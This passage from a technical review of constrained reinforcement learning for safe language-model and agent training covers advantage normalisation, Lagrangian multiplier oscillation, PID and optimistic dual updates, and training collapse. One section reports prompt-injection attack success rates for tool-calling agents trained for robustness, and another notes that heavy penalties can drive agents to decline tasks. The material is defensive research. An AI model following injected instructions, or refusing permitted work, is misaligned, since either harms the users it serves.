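| Joint normalisation | 0.91 | −1.69 | 0.39 | None |
| Separate normalisation | 3.89 | −7.66 | 1.89 | Proportional |
| Unscaled | 1.75 | −3.25 | 0.75 | Proportional |
| CorrGRPO | 1.90 | −3.53 | 0.82 | Proportional |

(Constrained GRPO would divide the separately normalised values by 6, so that the weights sum to 1.)

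However, CorrGRPO would produce enormous advantages in some groups where reward and cost are perfectly correlated. If four attempts are unsafe successes and four are harmless failures, $\sqrt{2 - 2\rho}$ is zero, so the formula divides a nonzero number by $\epsilon$ alone unless $\lambda$ is exactly 1. An agent that can succeed only by breaking a rule would generate such groups regularly. CorrGRPO therefore needs a minimum value for the denominator when it is combined with a multiplier.

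Hu and colleagues trained three tool-calling agent models in AgentDojo, giving one point for completing the user's task during an attack and one point for not carrying out the attacker's task. They used no budget or multiplier. The table gives results on two other benchmarks. Joint accuracy on Agent Security Bench combines task success with resistance to attacks.

| Model | Joint accuracy, GRPO | Joint accuracy, CorrGRPO | InjecAgent attacks that succeeded, GRPO | InjecAgent attacks that succeeded, CorrGRPO |
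|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.9% | 18.1% | 8.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.4% | 47.9% | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 58.6% | 13.9% | 8.0% |

CorrGRPO did better throughout, but correlations may not be the reason. Both rewards are 0 or 1, so there is little scale imbalance to correct. When the two rewards vary equally, CorrGRPO's advantages are at most half as large as GRPO's, and smaller updates could help generalisation by themselves. The agent comparison has no run with unscaled advantages, which would have helped separate these explanations. On AgentDojo itself, attacks succeeded slightly more often with CorrGRPO than with GRPO for two of the three models, though always in less than 2% of cases.

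### Constrained GRPO in a gridworld, driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders of normalisation in a simulated 10-by-10 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal, avoid the 20% of tiles that were lava and keep its battery above 10%. Each of the two constraints had a budget of 1%, and they ran training five times with each method.

With joint normalisation, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, the rates rose towards the budget as the multipliers adjusted, and the runs varied less. Joint normalisation kept violations lower than the budget required, and in related runs with other constraints the jointly normalised agents were worse at reaching the goal.

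Fixed penalties gave a similar contrast. Under joint normalisation, a lava weight of only 0.01 made the agent avoid lava almost completely, while under separate normalisation the effect grew gradually with the weight. Cancellation probably explains much of this difference. The reward for reaching the goal is sparse, so many groups of eight must have been all successes or all failures. In those groups the weight cancels out, and any lava penalty above zero acts at full strength.

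On the NAVSIM driving benchmark, separate normalisation raised the constrained model's score from 0.743 to 0.774 in stage 1 and from 0.436 to 0.516 in stage 2. With fixed weights, it also raised the stage 1 score, from 0.445 to 0.490 for equal weights and from 0.463 to 0.623 for the chosen weights.

In the jointly normalised constrained run, the multiplier for staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on driving quality fell almost to zero. Yet the car still left the area too often, and its progress along the route kept increasing for much of training. Normalisation seems to have cancelled the reduction in driving quality's weight. If all plans in a group stay in the drivable area, or all leave it, driving quality may be the only thing that differs between them, and normalisation restores its tiny weight to full strength.

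The third test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required correct answers, the right format and an integer result. The limits on wrong answers were 25%, 10% and 5% for the three model sizes. The table shows the share of correct answers on the test set.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | **89.1%** |
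| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Constrained GRPO, joint | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | **71.2%** | **80.2%** | 88.7% |

Separate normalisation beat joint normalisation at every size. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with joint normalisation wrote the shortest answers, averaging 120 tokens against 257 with separate normalisation, but this brevity apparently lowered its accuracy. GDPO had no correctness threshold, so its normalisation alone doesn't explain its lower accuracy. The models met their limits on the training problems, but no constrained model reached its correctness target on the test set.

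PPO-Lagrangian, which uses critics instead of groups, was slightly more accurate on the largest model and had the best stage 2 driving score. Separate normalisation therefore fixes a problem that GRPO creates, and anyone able to train critics may not need it. None of these three tests involved an agent with tools, and on GSM8K the "cost" was a wrong answer rather than harm.

### Four advantages under one budget

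Han compared four ways of scaling the advantage on the small vision-language model described earlier, with the open scorer and a 10% budget for both harmful answers and refusals. The table gives harmful answers on held-out prompts. All columns except the three-seed means come from one training seed, and the KL divergence is from the calibrated run.

| Advantage | No budget | Budget, raw scorer | Budget, calibrated | Calibrated, mean of three seeds | KL divergence |
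|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, divided by group standard deviation | 8.0% | not given | 10.6% | 10.2% | 0.037 |
| Joint, divided by batch standard deviation | 8.3% | 7.7% | 7.5% | not given | 0.032 |
| Unscaled | 13.3% | 12.7% | 7.1% | 6.1% | 0.024 |
| Separate normalisation | 8.0% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 0.048 |

With standard GRPO normalisation, adding a calibrated budget did not reduce harm. Across three seeds, harm averaged 10.2% with the budget and 8.9% without it. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the estimated harm rate in training stayed between 15% and 21%, well over budget.

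Cancellation explains why the budget had no benefit but not why harm was higher. Calibration may have caused the higher harm. The penalty uses calibrated scores, which contain ties, so a large multiplier makes the tied scores dominate the sum and hides finer differences in the raw reward. In a run with a different scorer and unscaled advantages, harm rose from 5.7% to 7.0% when Han also used calibrated scores in the base reward.

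Dividing by the batch standard deviation preserves the relative weight of harmful and harmless prompts, but a larger multiplier then mainly shrinks the updates on harmless prompts instead of strengthening those on harmful ones. The three results for this method are too close to distinguish statistically. GDPO also ends with a division by the batch standard deviation, so it could weaken a multiplier's effect in the same way, though Han didn't test it.

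Both methods that preserve the multiplier benefited from the budget. Averaged over three seeds, harm with unscaled advantages fell from 13.1% without a budget to 6.1% with one. Separate normalisation reached the lowest harm, but its policy moved about twice as far from the reference model in KL divergence. Han didn't compare the two at equal KL, so a longer run or a higher learning rate might have closed some of the gap for unscaled advantages.

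## Why the multiplier becomes unstable on long rollouts

The multiplier $\lambda$ can rise and fall throughout a training run, even when the advantages preserve its effect. The dual update changes $\lambda$ a little after each batch, but the policy takes many batches to respond, and by then $\lambda$ has moved too far.

### One cycle of the multiplier

With a 2% budget and no KL penalty, the two-strategy agent does best by always using the risky strategy (10% violations) when $\lambda$ is below 2 and always using the careful one (no violations) when $\lambda$ is above 2. Suppose the dual update has a step size of 0.5, and the policy needs 20 updates to switch strategies after $\lambda$ crosses 2. Each update then adds $0.5 \times (0.10 - 0.02) = 0.04$ to $\lambda$ while the agent is risky and subtracts $0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$ while it is careful.

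| Updates | Strategy | Violation rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | Risky | 10% | Rises from 0 to 2 |
| 50–70 | Still risky | 10% | Rises to 2.8 |
| 70–150 | Careful | 0% | Falls to 2 |
| 150–170 | Still careful | 0% | Falls to 1.8 |
| 170–195 | Risky | 10% | Rises to 2.8 |

The cycle then repeats every 125 updates, with 25 risky updates and 100 careful ones. Over a full cycle, the violation rate averages exactly 2% and the success rate 74%, which is the best possible for this budget. But no single checkpoint has these rates. Someone who stops training at a random update has a one in five chance of keeping an agent that violates the constraint at five times the permitted rate.

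A smaller step size doesn't stop the oscillation if the delay stays the same. With a step size of 0.05, $\lambda$ would only vary between 1.98 and 2.08, but the agent would still switch between the two extremes on the same schedule, because its behaviour changes abruptly at $\lambda = 2$. A KL penalty makes that change more gradual, but if the penalty is weak ($\beta = 0.005$), a change of about 0.2 in $\lambda$ is still enough to switch the agent from one extreme to the other.

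The difference between the average policy and the last one also appears in the theory. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that standard methods for constrained RLHF generally have convergence guarantees only for the average policy, and gives an example in which the last iterate fails to converge. The example has no KL penalty, so it doesn't prove that the same failure occurs with one.

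### Integral control

If $\lambda$ stays above zero and below any cap, its value after $k$ updates is

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_0 + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(\hat J_{C,i} - d\big)$$

where $\hat J_{C,i}$ is the measured cost in batch $i$. Control engineers call this integral control, because the control signal depends on the accumulated error. An early excess stays in the sum until an equal amount of under-budget behaviour cancels it. The multiplier therefore peaks at the moment cost falls back to the budget, a quarter of a cycle after cost itself peaked. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed this lag when training simulated robots.

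The two-strategy example shows why the swings can persist even without a delay. Suppose the probability $p$ of the risky strategy follows the slope of the Lagrangian, and treat the updates as continuous, with $\alpha$ as the multiplier's speed:

$$\dot p = 0.2 - 0.1\lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha(0.1p - 0.02) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ddot p = -0.01\,\alpha\,(p - 0.2)$$

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, so $p$ oscillates around the correct value, 0.2, and never settles. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the friction comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. Here both are linear in $p$, so there is no friction. Adding a KL penalty introduces some.

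In the spring equation, a faster multiplier gives shorter and smaller swings in behaviour. Stooke and colleagues measured the same effect in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, where cost oscillated or overshot in most environments. As they raised the multiplier's step size, the cost oscillations shrank and eventually disappeared, but the robots earned less reward. At the highest settings, noise in the measured cost swung the relative weight on cost between extremes, which left the policy little chance to learn the task. A delay also makes $\lambda$ overshoot by roughly the step size times the excess cost times the delay. Stooke and colleagues' remedy is PID control, which also adjusts $\lambda$ in response to the current cost and its rate of change.

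Oscillation doesn't always ruin the final result. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks. With the ordinary dual update, the average cost at the end of training met the limit in 12 of 16 combinations of task and limit, and exceeded it by at most 11% in the other four. Individual runs varied much more. In one task with a limit of 400, the cost across ten runs averaged 323, with a standard deviation of 163.

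Fixed multipliers chosen from a sweep missed the limit in 7 of the 16 combinations, and some were far too strict. For a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 25, the chosen multiplier gave a cost of 0.5 and an average return of −2,602, while the ordinary dual update gave a cost of 27.8 and an average return of 3,387. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of the fixed multipliers' errors to the smoothing they used to choose them, but the results still show how sensitive behaviour can be to $\lambda$.

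Evidence from language models is thinner. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that the multiplier rose while cost exceeded the threshold and fell once cost dropped below it, but the run lasted only 20 steps, too few to reveal a repeating cycle. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026), a coding model learned under a limit on the average number of questions it asked per episode. With limits of 0.5 and 0.75, the multiplier rose early and settled at a positive value. Questions are common and a program can count them exactly, so each batch gives a good estimate of the cost. Serious safety violations are harder to measure because they are rare.

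### How little a batch says about a rare violation

If an agent violates the constraint in 2% of trajectories and the budget is 1%, $\lambda$ should rise. But a batch of 64 independent trajectories has a $0.98^{64} \approx 27\%$ chance of containing no violations, and the dual update then lowers $\lambda$. A single violation puts the batch's measured rate at 1.6%, which is over budget. So if the agent's true rate is 0.5%, $\lambda$ should fall, but it rises after the roughly 27% of batches that contain a violation.

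With 256 independent trajectories, the measured rate is under budget if there are at most two violations, which happens about 11% of the time. But trajectories in a GRPO batch aren't independent. If a shared folder contains a tempting dataset, all eight attempts at that prompt face the same temptation. For groups of size $m$ whose members have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of trajectories is

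$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{256}{1 + 7 \times 0.3} \approx 83$$

| Batch | Effective size | Standard error of the violation rate | Chance that it looks under budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 independent trajectories | 64 | 1.75 points | 27% |
| 256 independent trajectories | 256 | 0.88 points | 11% |
| 32 prompts with 8 attempts each, $\rho = 0.3$ | 83 | 1.54 points | 30% |

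The 30% figure assumes a correlation of 0.3 and violation probabilities that vary between prompts according to a beta distribution. It is slightly higher than the figure for 64 independent trajectories because clustering leaves more batches with few or no violations.

Sampling more prompts with fewer attempts each would give a better cost estimate for the same number of rollouts. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) uses one rollout per prompt to avoid waiting for the rest of a group to finish. This would also remove the correlation between rollouts of the same prompt from the cost estimate. GRPO can't use single rollouts because it needs the group to compute its baseline.

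The dual update is linear in the measured cost, apart from clipping at zero or the cap, so these errors don't push $\lambda$ in a consistent direction. They matter because the step size multiplies the noise as well as the signal. If a trainer wants $\lambda$ to rise by 2 within 50 updates when the agent is one point over budget, the step size must be 4. With 64 independent trajectories per batch, sampling noise over those 50 updates then gives $\lambda$ a standard deviation of about 0.5. This is harmless if behaviour changes gradually with $\lambda$, but it is enough to switch the two-strategy agent from one strategy to the other when $\beta = 0.005$.

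Averaging over past batches reduces the noise but increases the delay. At a 2% violation rate, an average over the last 20 batches of 64 has a standard error of 0.39 percentage points, but its measurements are on average about ten updates old. The 128-response window in the PKU-Alignment script would have a standard error of 1.2 points at the same violation rate.

### What agents add

Agents make the noise and the delay worse. Most of the effects on the multiplier described here are calculated, because the studies had no safety multiplier and measured reward, response quality or training stability instead.

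A trajectory with forty tool calls takes far longer to produce than a chat response, so trainers can collect fewer of them. Estimating a 2% violation rate with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points takes about 3,100 independent trajectories, or about 9,700 with the correlated groups above.

Trainers stop agents that reach a limit on turns or tokens, and some discard these truncated trajectories. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) removes very long failures before the policy update because the cause of the failure could be anywhere in the trajectory. That reason doesn't apply to the cost estimate. Suppose 192 of 256 trajectories finish, with a 1% violation rate, and the 64 unfinished ones have a 5% rate. The true rate is 2%, but a trainer who discards the unfinished trajectories measures 1%, which exactly meets a 1% budget.

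*EasyPPO* (2026) measured a similar effect on reward. When it excluded truncated responses from both the policy's and the critic's updates, the share of truncated responses approached 100% and overall reward stayed low, although the finished responses improved. Excluding them only from the policy's update worked better. A trainer with a safety budget could similarly leave unfinished trajectories out of the policy update but still count their violations in the dual update.

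In asynchronous training, some machines generate trajectories while others update the policy, so a trajectory may come from a policy several updates old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides this lag, or staleness, into the time a trajectory takes to generate and the time it then waits in a pool. Longer trajectories become staler during generation, so a rule that drops the stalest samples may mostly drop the harder problems. If long tasks also give an agent more opportunities to break rules, the same filter would lower the measured violation rate.

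Moderate staleness doesn't necessarily reduce data quality. In *DORA* (2026), responses from the current policy passed 58.9% of the time and responses one update old passed 55.6%, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. The median stale response was 47% longer, since harder problems take longer to answer. *DORA* also calculates that a lag of three updates could lower performance by at most 0.34 percentage points, because the policy improved by only 0.113% per update.

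The same calculation gives a larger error when the multiplier is in the middle of a swing. If the violation rate falls from 10% to zero over 20 updates, it changes by half a percentage point per update. A lag of three updates then makes the measured rate 1.5 points too high, which is more than a 1% budget. Importance weights only partly help. They correct for how likely the new policy would be to take each recorded action, but, as *FlashREINFORCE* notes, the histories in which the agent took those actions still come from the old policy.

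The dual update uses the total cost of a trajectory, so it can't respond until the trajectory has finished and a scorer has checked it. Tetteh and Fleming tried to get earlier warnings for simulated vehicles by adding an image model's danger score to the multiplier update. The score didn't rise during the 40 steps before a collision, and its effect on the multiplier was negligible. They also averaged the score over each training epoch, which would have hidden the timing of any warning.

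**Noisy judges.** A judge's errors add noise even after a correction for mean bias. Suppose a judge flags 90% of violations and 2% of safe trajectories, and the correction uses these exact rates. With 256 independent trajectories and a true violation rate of 2%, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.35 percentage points, compared with 0.88 for perfect labels. It is as noisy as an estimate from 107 perfectly labelled trajectories.

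**A changing mix of tasks.** Suppose a fifth of prompts involve shared files, and the agent violates the constraint in 10% of its attempts at those prompts and never elsewhere. Its overall violation rate is 2%. A batch of 32 prompts might easily contain four to nine that involve shared files, so the batch's expected violation rate would range from 1.3% to 2.8% with no change in the policy.

Separate multipliers for different kinds of task would reduce this problem. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) takes a similar approach, keeping one multiplier for each spending limit and raising it when agents given that limit overspend too often. Changing the mix of limits in a batch therefore doesn't by itself move any multiplier. The drawback is that each multiplier is updated from fewer trajectories.

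### A cost with the wrong shape

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, report a training collapse under a multiplier. They trained models on mathematics problems while limiting average response length to a budget of $B$ tokens. The standard Lagrangian gives a response of length $L$ the cost

$$\tilde c = \frac{L - B}{B}$$

which keeps falling as a response gets shorter, even when it is already well within the budget. With this linear cost and a budget of 550 tokens, the training accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 40% to 8%, and its average output shrank to fewer than 10 tokens. The model later recovered. After 350 steps its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 37.2%, almost the same as with their own method. A second model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, also collapsed early and recovered, but its test responses ended up much longer than with their method (3,281 tokens against 2,119).

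Their method, LACONIC, uses a clipped cost in the policy update:

$$c = \max\left\{\frac{L - B}{B},\; 0\right\}$$

All responses within the budget now have a cost of zero, so shortening them further has no benefit. The dual update still uses the average of the linear cost, which lets $\lambda$ fall when responses are short. With everything else unchanged, this change prevented the collapse. Increasing the multiplier's step size from 0.001 to 0.01 made little difference, which suggests that the shape of the cost function mattered more than the speed of the dual update.

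Liu, Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse to constant pressure to shorten every response. GRPO's normalisation probably strengthened that pressure. They normalise reward and cost jointly, so in a group where every answer is wrong, $\lambda$ cancels and the shortest answer gets a large positive advantage even if $\lambda$ is tiny. As accuracy falls, more groups become uniformly wrong, which increases the pressure further. The clipped cost breaks this loop, because wrong answers that are all within budget get identical scores and cause no update. The ablation doesn't test this explanation separately.

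A 0-or-1 violation cost is already clipped at zero because it can't be negative. Safe RLHF's cost model is closer to the linear version because its scores have no lower limit. A trainer could clip them by raising every score below the safety boundary to that boundary during the policy update. Clipping doesn't prevent every kind of collapse, because a large $\lambda$ can still encourage the agent to decline the task, which is its equivalent of a ten-token answer.

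LACONIC also caps $\lambda$ so that a correct answer over the length limit always scores higher than a wrong one within it. Applying the same rule to a 0-or-1 violation cost would keep $\lambda$ below 1. This is usually too low for safety, because an unsafe success would always outscore a harmless failure.

The paper's convergence theorem also gives conditions under which the multiplier should settle. It assumes that the trainer fully re-optimises the policy before every dual update and that the average cost changes continuously with $\lambda$. If the average cost changes by at most $\gamma$ per unit of $\lambda$, a step size of up to $1/\gamma$ is safe. In the two-strategy example, $\gamma$ is 0.05 when $\beta = 0.05$, which allows step sizes of up to 20, and 0.5 when $\beta = 0.005$, which allows step sizes of up to 2. Without a KL penalty, behaviour jumps at $\lambda = 2$, so no step size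 satisfies the condition. In real training, the policy only partly adapts between dual updates, which violates the first assumption and causes the delay.

### Collapse without a multiplier

A collapse during constrained training may not be caused by the constraint. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with ordinary GRPO and no safety cost. All four of their models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, collapsed within 300 steps.

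The collapse had three phases. At first, reward rose but the probability the model assigned to correct trajectories stayed flat. That probability then declined slowly, from about step 60 to step 120 in the reported run, while reward kept rising and the gradients looked normal. Finally, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded, and reward collapsed. The model's output also became much more random before the end, although response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed.

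Deng and colleagues attribute the instability to GRPO giving every token in a trajectory the same advantage. By step 140, about 60% of the incorrect trajectories began with a search that returned the same documents as a search in a correct trajectory, and the update penalised those good searches along with the mistakes that followed. Adding a term that penalises drops in the probability of trajectories with non-negative advantages kept all four models stable. A weight of 0.01 on this term only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, but a weight of 0.2 prevented it.

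This is good evidence that falling probabilities are part of the problem, though a term that restrains the policy could also help if the cause were something else. Other researchers blame differences between the software that generates trajectories and the software that trains on them, or low-probability incorrect responses. Asynchronous training can also cause a collapse. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that staleness and the learning rate together determine whether training stays stable, and that lowering the learning rate sometimes only postpones the collapse.

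A safety penalty could plausibly trigger the decline that Deng and colleagues describe, because a large $\lambda$ also penalises the many sensible steps in an unsafe trajectory. To test whether the multiplier is responsible, a trainer can restart from a checkpoint saved before the collapse with $\lambda$ fixed at zero. If the model still collapses, the multiplier isn't necessary for the failure. Otherwise, the logs can help separate the possible causes. A rising multiplier followed by very short outputs or frequent refusals suggests an excessive or badly shaped penalty, while a long decline in the probability of successful trajectories suggests the problem found in search agents.

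## Ways to steady or replace the multiplier

A multiplier becomes unstable when its updates lag and rely on noisy measurements. The simplest remedies change only the dual update, while more drastic ones set the multiplier before training or remove it. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from simulated robots and single-turn chat.

### Smoothing, slower steps, caps and normalised weights

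Smoothing replaces each batch's measured cost with a moving average:

$$\bar J_k = a\,\bar J_{k-1} + (1-a)\,\hat J_{C,k}$$

This reduces noise but adds delay. With $a = 0.95$, the measurements are 19 updates old on average, which would roughly double the two-strategy agent's overshoot.

Slower dual steps give the policy more time to adapt. Many convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that this allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. With a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the two-strategy agent's multiplier takes 500 updates to reach 2, and the agent violates the constraint in 10% of runs until then. Starting the multiplier at a higher value shortens this period. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, warns that with a low starting value, safe policies take longer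 to find.

A cap stops the multiplier from growing without limit, as it did in the collapses that Ji, Chen and colleagues saw in Safe RLHF-V. Duality gives a way to choose one. If $\bar\pi$ is any policy strictly under budget and strong duality holds, then

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{V(d) - J_R(\bar\pi)}{d - J_C(\bar\pi)}$$

For the two-strategy agent, the careful strategy gives a bound of $(0.74 - 0.70)/0.02 = 2$, which equals the optimal multiplier. A trainer doesn't know $V(d)$ in advance, but can replace it with the maximum possible success rate, 100%, to get a looser bound of 15. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* sets its cap at twice a bound of this kind, although in practice the researchers tune the bound by experiment.

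Softmax normalisation limits the weights in the policy update. The trainer keeps an unrestricted number $z_j$ for each cost and computes

$$w_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{1 + \sum_i e^{z_i}}, \qquad w_0 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

where $w_0$ is the weight on reward. The ratio $w_j/w_0$ is $e^{z_j}$, which plays the role of the usual multiplier. With one cost, this is Safe RLHF's division by $1+\lambda$. It keeps a large multiplier from inflating the update, but if no policy can meet the budget, the weight on reward still shrinks towards zero. Recovery can also be slow. If the trainer updates $z$ by differentiating through the softmax, the step is proportional to $w(1-w)$ for a single cost, which is 25 times smaller at $w = 0.99$ than at $w = 0.5$. Stooke and colleagues suggested controlling this weight directly but left the experiment to later work.

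### PID control

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds two terms to the ordinary dual update, which is integral control. In Stooke and colleagues' version, $\Delta_k = \hat J_{C,k} - d$ is the excess cost, and $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$I_k = (I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)_+, \qquad \lambda_k = \big(K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D (\hat J_{C,k} - \hat J_{C,k-1})_+\big)_+$$

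Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the ordinary update.

**The proportional term** raises the penalty as soon as cost exceeds the budget and stops adding to it as soon as cost returns. In the two-strategy example, the ordinary update made the probability $p$ of the risky strategy behave like a weight on a frictionless spring. The proportional term adds friction:

$$\ddot p = -0.01\,\alpha\,(p - 0.2) - 0.01\,K_P\,\dot p$$

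The swings now die out over time, and they don't occur at all once $K_P$ reaches $20\sqrt\alpha$. The resting point is still $p = 0.2$, because the proportional term is zero when cost equals the budget.

**The integral term** is still necessary because the other two terms are zero at the budget, so only the accumulated sum can keep the multiplier at the positive value the constraint requires.

**The derivative term** reacts to rising cost, even when the cost is still under budget. It ignores falling cost, so it doesn't slow improvement. In one simulated robot task, it removed the overshoot that remained with the other two terms.

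The derivative term is the most sensitive to noise because it subtracts one noisy estimate from another. With batches of 64 and a steady violation rate of 2%, the difference between consecutive measurements has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. The controller counts only the increases, so the noise doesn't average out, and the derivative term adds about $0.009 K_D$ to the multiplier on average even though the true rate is constant. Stooke and colleagues smooth the signal and compare measurements 15 updates apart. If the violation rate is rising by half a point per update, it rises by 7.5 points over 15 updates, which is easy to see above the noise, but by only half a point between consecutive batches.

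Stooke and colleagues tested these controllers with PPO in four Safety Gym environments. They measured the total cost above the limit over all of training, which matters for robots that can do damage while they learn. Adding proportional control reduced this total in all four environments for every integral gain below 0.1. In a difficult task with a four-legged robot, it also kept returns high at settings where the ordinary update lost either reward or safety.

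The gains depend on the scale of the reward, since multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the optimal $\lambda$ by ten. Stooke and colleagues therefore multiply the cost gradient by $\|\nabla J_R\| / \|\nabla J_C\|$, the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, so that reward and cost have equal weight at $\lambda = 1$. Training runs with this correction looked nearly identical when rewards were scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. The ratio would need an upper limit for an agent that rarely violates the constraint, because the cost gradient can be close to zero in a batch without violations.

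*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) addresses a different problem. If the initial policy is very unsafe, the integral grows so large that the penalty lasts long after the agent becomes safe. The proposed fix replaces the sum with a weighted average:

$$I_{k+1} = I_k + w(\Delta_k - I_k)$$

This stops the build-up but also removes the integral's main advantage. When training settles, $I$ equals the current excess $\Delta$, so the multiplier is $(K_P + K_I)\Delta$ and stays positive only if the agent remains over budget. If the gains sum to 100, the two-strategy agent with a KL strength of 0.05 would settle at a violation rate of about 4.2%, more than twice its budget.

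*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In a simulated car task, both earned an average reward of 2.91, and the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it. But the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions newer controllers based on active disturbance rejection, another technique from control engineering.

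### Learned and fixed multipliers on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues compared the ordinary dual update, a PID controller and fixed multipliers. They first measured how much return is achievable at each level of cost by training agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten random seeds per setting, for 2,000 runs in total. They then used another 480 runs to compare the three methods at two cost limits per task: 10 and 25 for four navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 for four tasks in which a robot had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit.

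| Method | Missed the tighter limit (of 8 tasks) | Missed the looser limit (of 8 tasks) | Highest return within the limit (of 16 settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier from the sweep | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ordinary dual update | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| PID controller | 5 | 2 | 6 |

In the remaining setting, all three methods exceeded the limit. The same method did best at both limits in only one of the eight tasks, so a comparison at a single limit can be misleading. When the ordinary update exceeded a limit, it did so only slightly, while the PID controller had an average cost of 27.5 in one navigation task with a limit of 10.

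This is weak evidence against PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with $K_P = K_I = 0.0001$ and $K_D = 0$. At these gains, an excess cost of 10 contributes 0.001 through the proportional term, and the integral term adds another 0.001 per update. If the multiplier changes once per 20,000 simulation steps, a constant excess of 10 would raise it by only 1.75 over the whole run. When Stooke and colleagues scaled their gradients in the same way, they used a proportional gain about 100 times larger, after adjusting for the fact that they divided costs by ten. Spoor and colleagues' controller may have been too slow for the tight limits.

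The sweep also showed why one multiplier can't suit every cost limit. In one navigation task, return rose steeply as the limit increased to about 20 and hardly changed after that. The best multiplier equals the slope of this curve, so it is high at a limit of 10 and low at 100. Because results varied widely between seeds, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

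### Optimistic updates

The ordinary dual update is always one step behind, because it reacts to a policy that is about to change. Optimistic methods predict the next gradient from the last two. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, the version used for training is

$$\ln\lambda_{t+1} = \ln\lambda_t + \eta\,(2g_t - g_{t-1})$$

where $g_t$ is the ordinary gradient for the logarithm of the multiplier. It is positive when cost is over budget. Adding up the updates from step 1 to step $T$ shows that this closely resembles PID control:

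$$\ln\lambda_{T+1} = \ln\lambda_1 + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t + \eta\,(g_T - g_0)$$

The sum is an integral term, and $\eta g_T$ is a proportional term with the same gain. The optimistic update is therefore proportional-integral control of $\ln\lambda$ with one gain to tune instead of two.

The full method also predicts the policy, so it keeps an actual and a predicted version of both the policy and the multiplier. At each step, the trainer first computes the predictions. It then updates the actual policy using the predicted multiplier, and the actual multiplier using the predicted policy's cost.

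The main theorem guarantees last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final checkpoint approaches the optimum as training continues. The distance from the optimal policy and multiplier shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. If the guarantee covered only the average over checkpoints, the two-strategy agent could still cycle endlessly.

The theorem assumes that some policy is strictly under budget, that rewards are bounded and that the trainer can optimise directly over all probability distributions on responses. For a policy with weights, it assumes a convex set of allowed weights and nearly exact natural-gradient steps, which use the curvature of the KL divergence. The final policy is then only guaranteed to get close to the optimum, and how close depends partly on the training errors.

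Several of these assumptions fail for language models. The researchers train with PPO's clipping instead of natural gradients. The assumption about training errors covers only the policy update, but rare violations mainly add noise to the measured cost. The theorem also requires the policy to give every possible response at least some minimum probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 500-token responses, there are $10^{2500}$ possible responses, so this minimum can't exceed $10^{-2500}$. Since the distance from the optimum depends on this minimum, the guarantee probably isn't useful in practice at this scale.

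The method does work in a small example from the same paper. A policy chooses between two responses, and the budget allows the more rewarding one 30% of the time. With a KL penalty of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, ordinary updates kept oscillating while the optimistic ones converged. But a linear approximation near the solution suggests that simultaneous ordinary updates would also converge with a dual step size below about 0.24. Ordinary updates would converge even at 0.6 if each dual update used the new policy's cost instead of the old one's.

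The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with the reward and cost models released for Safe RLHF. The optimistic method met the constraint, while the ordinary one ended with worse safety. However, the researchers chose step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable, including a dual step size of 0.5, compared with 0.04 in Safe RLHF's last two rounds. The experiment is evidence that the optimistic method can work with poorly chosen step sizes, but not that it improves on a well-tuned ordinary method.

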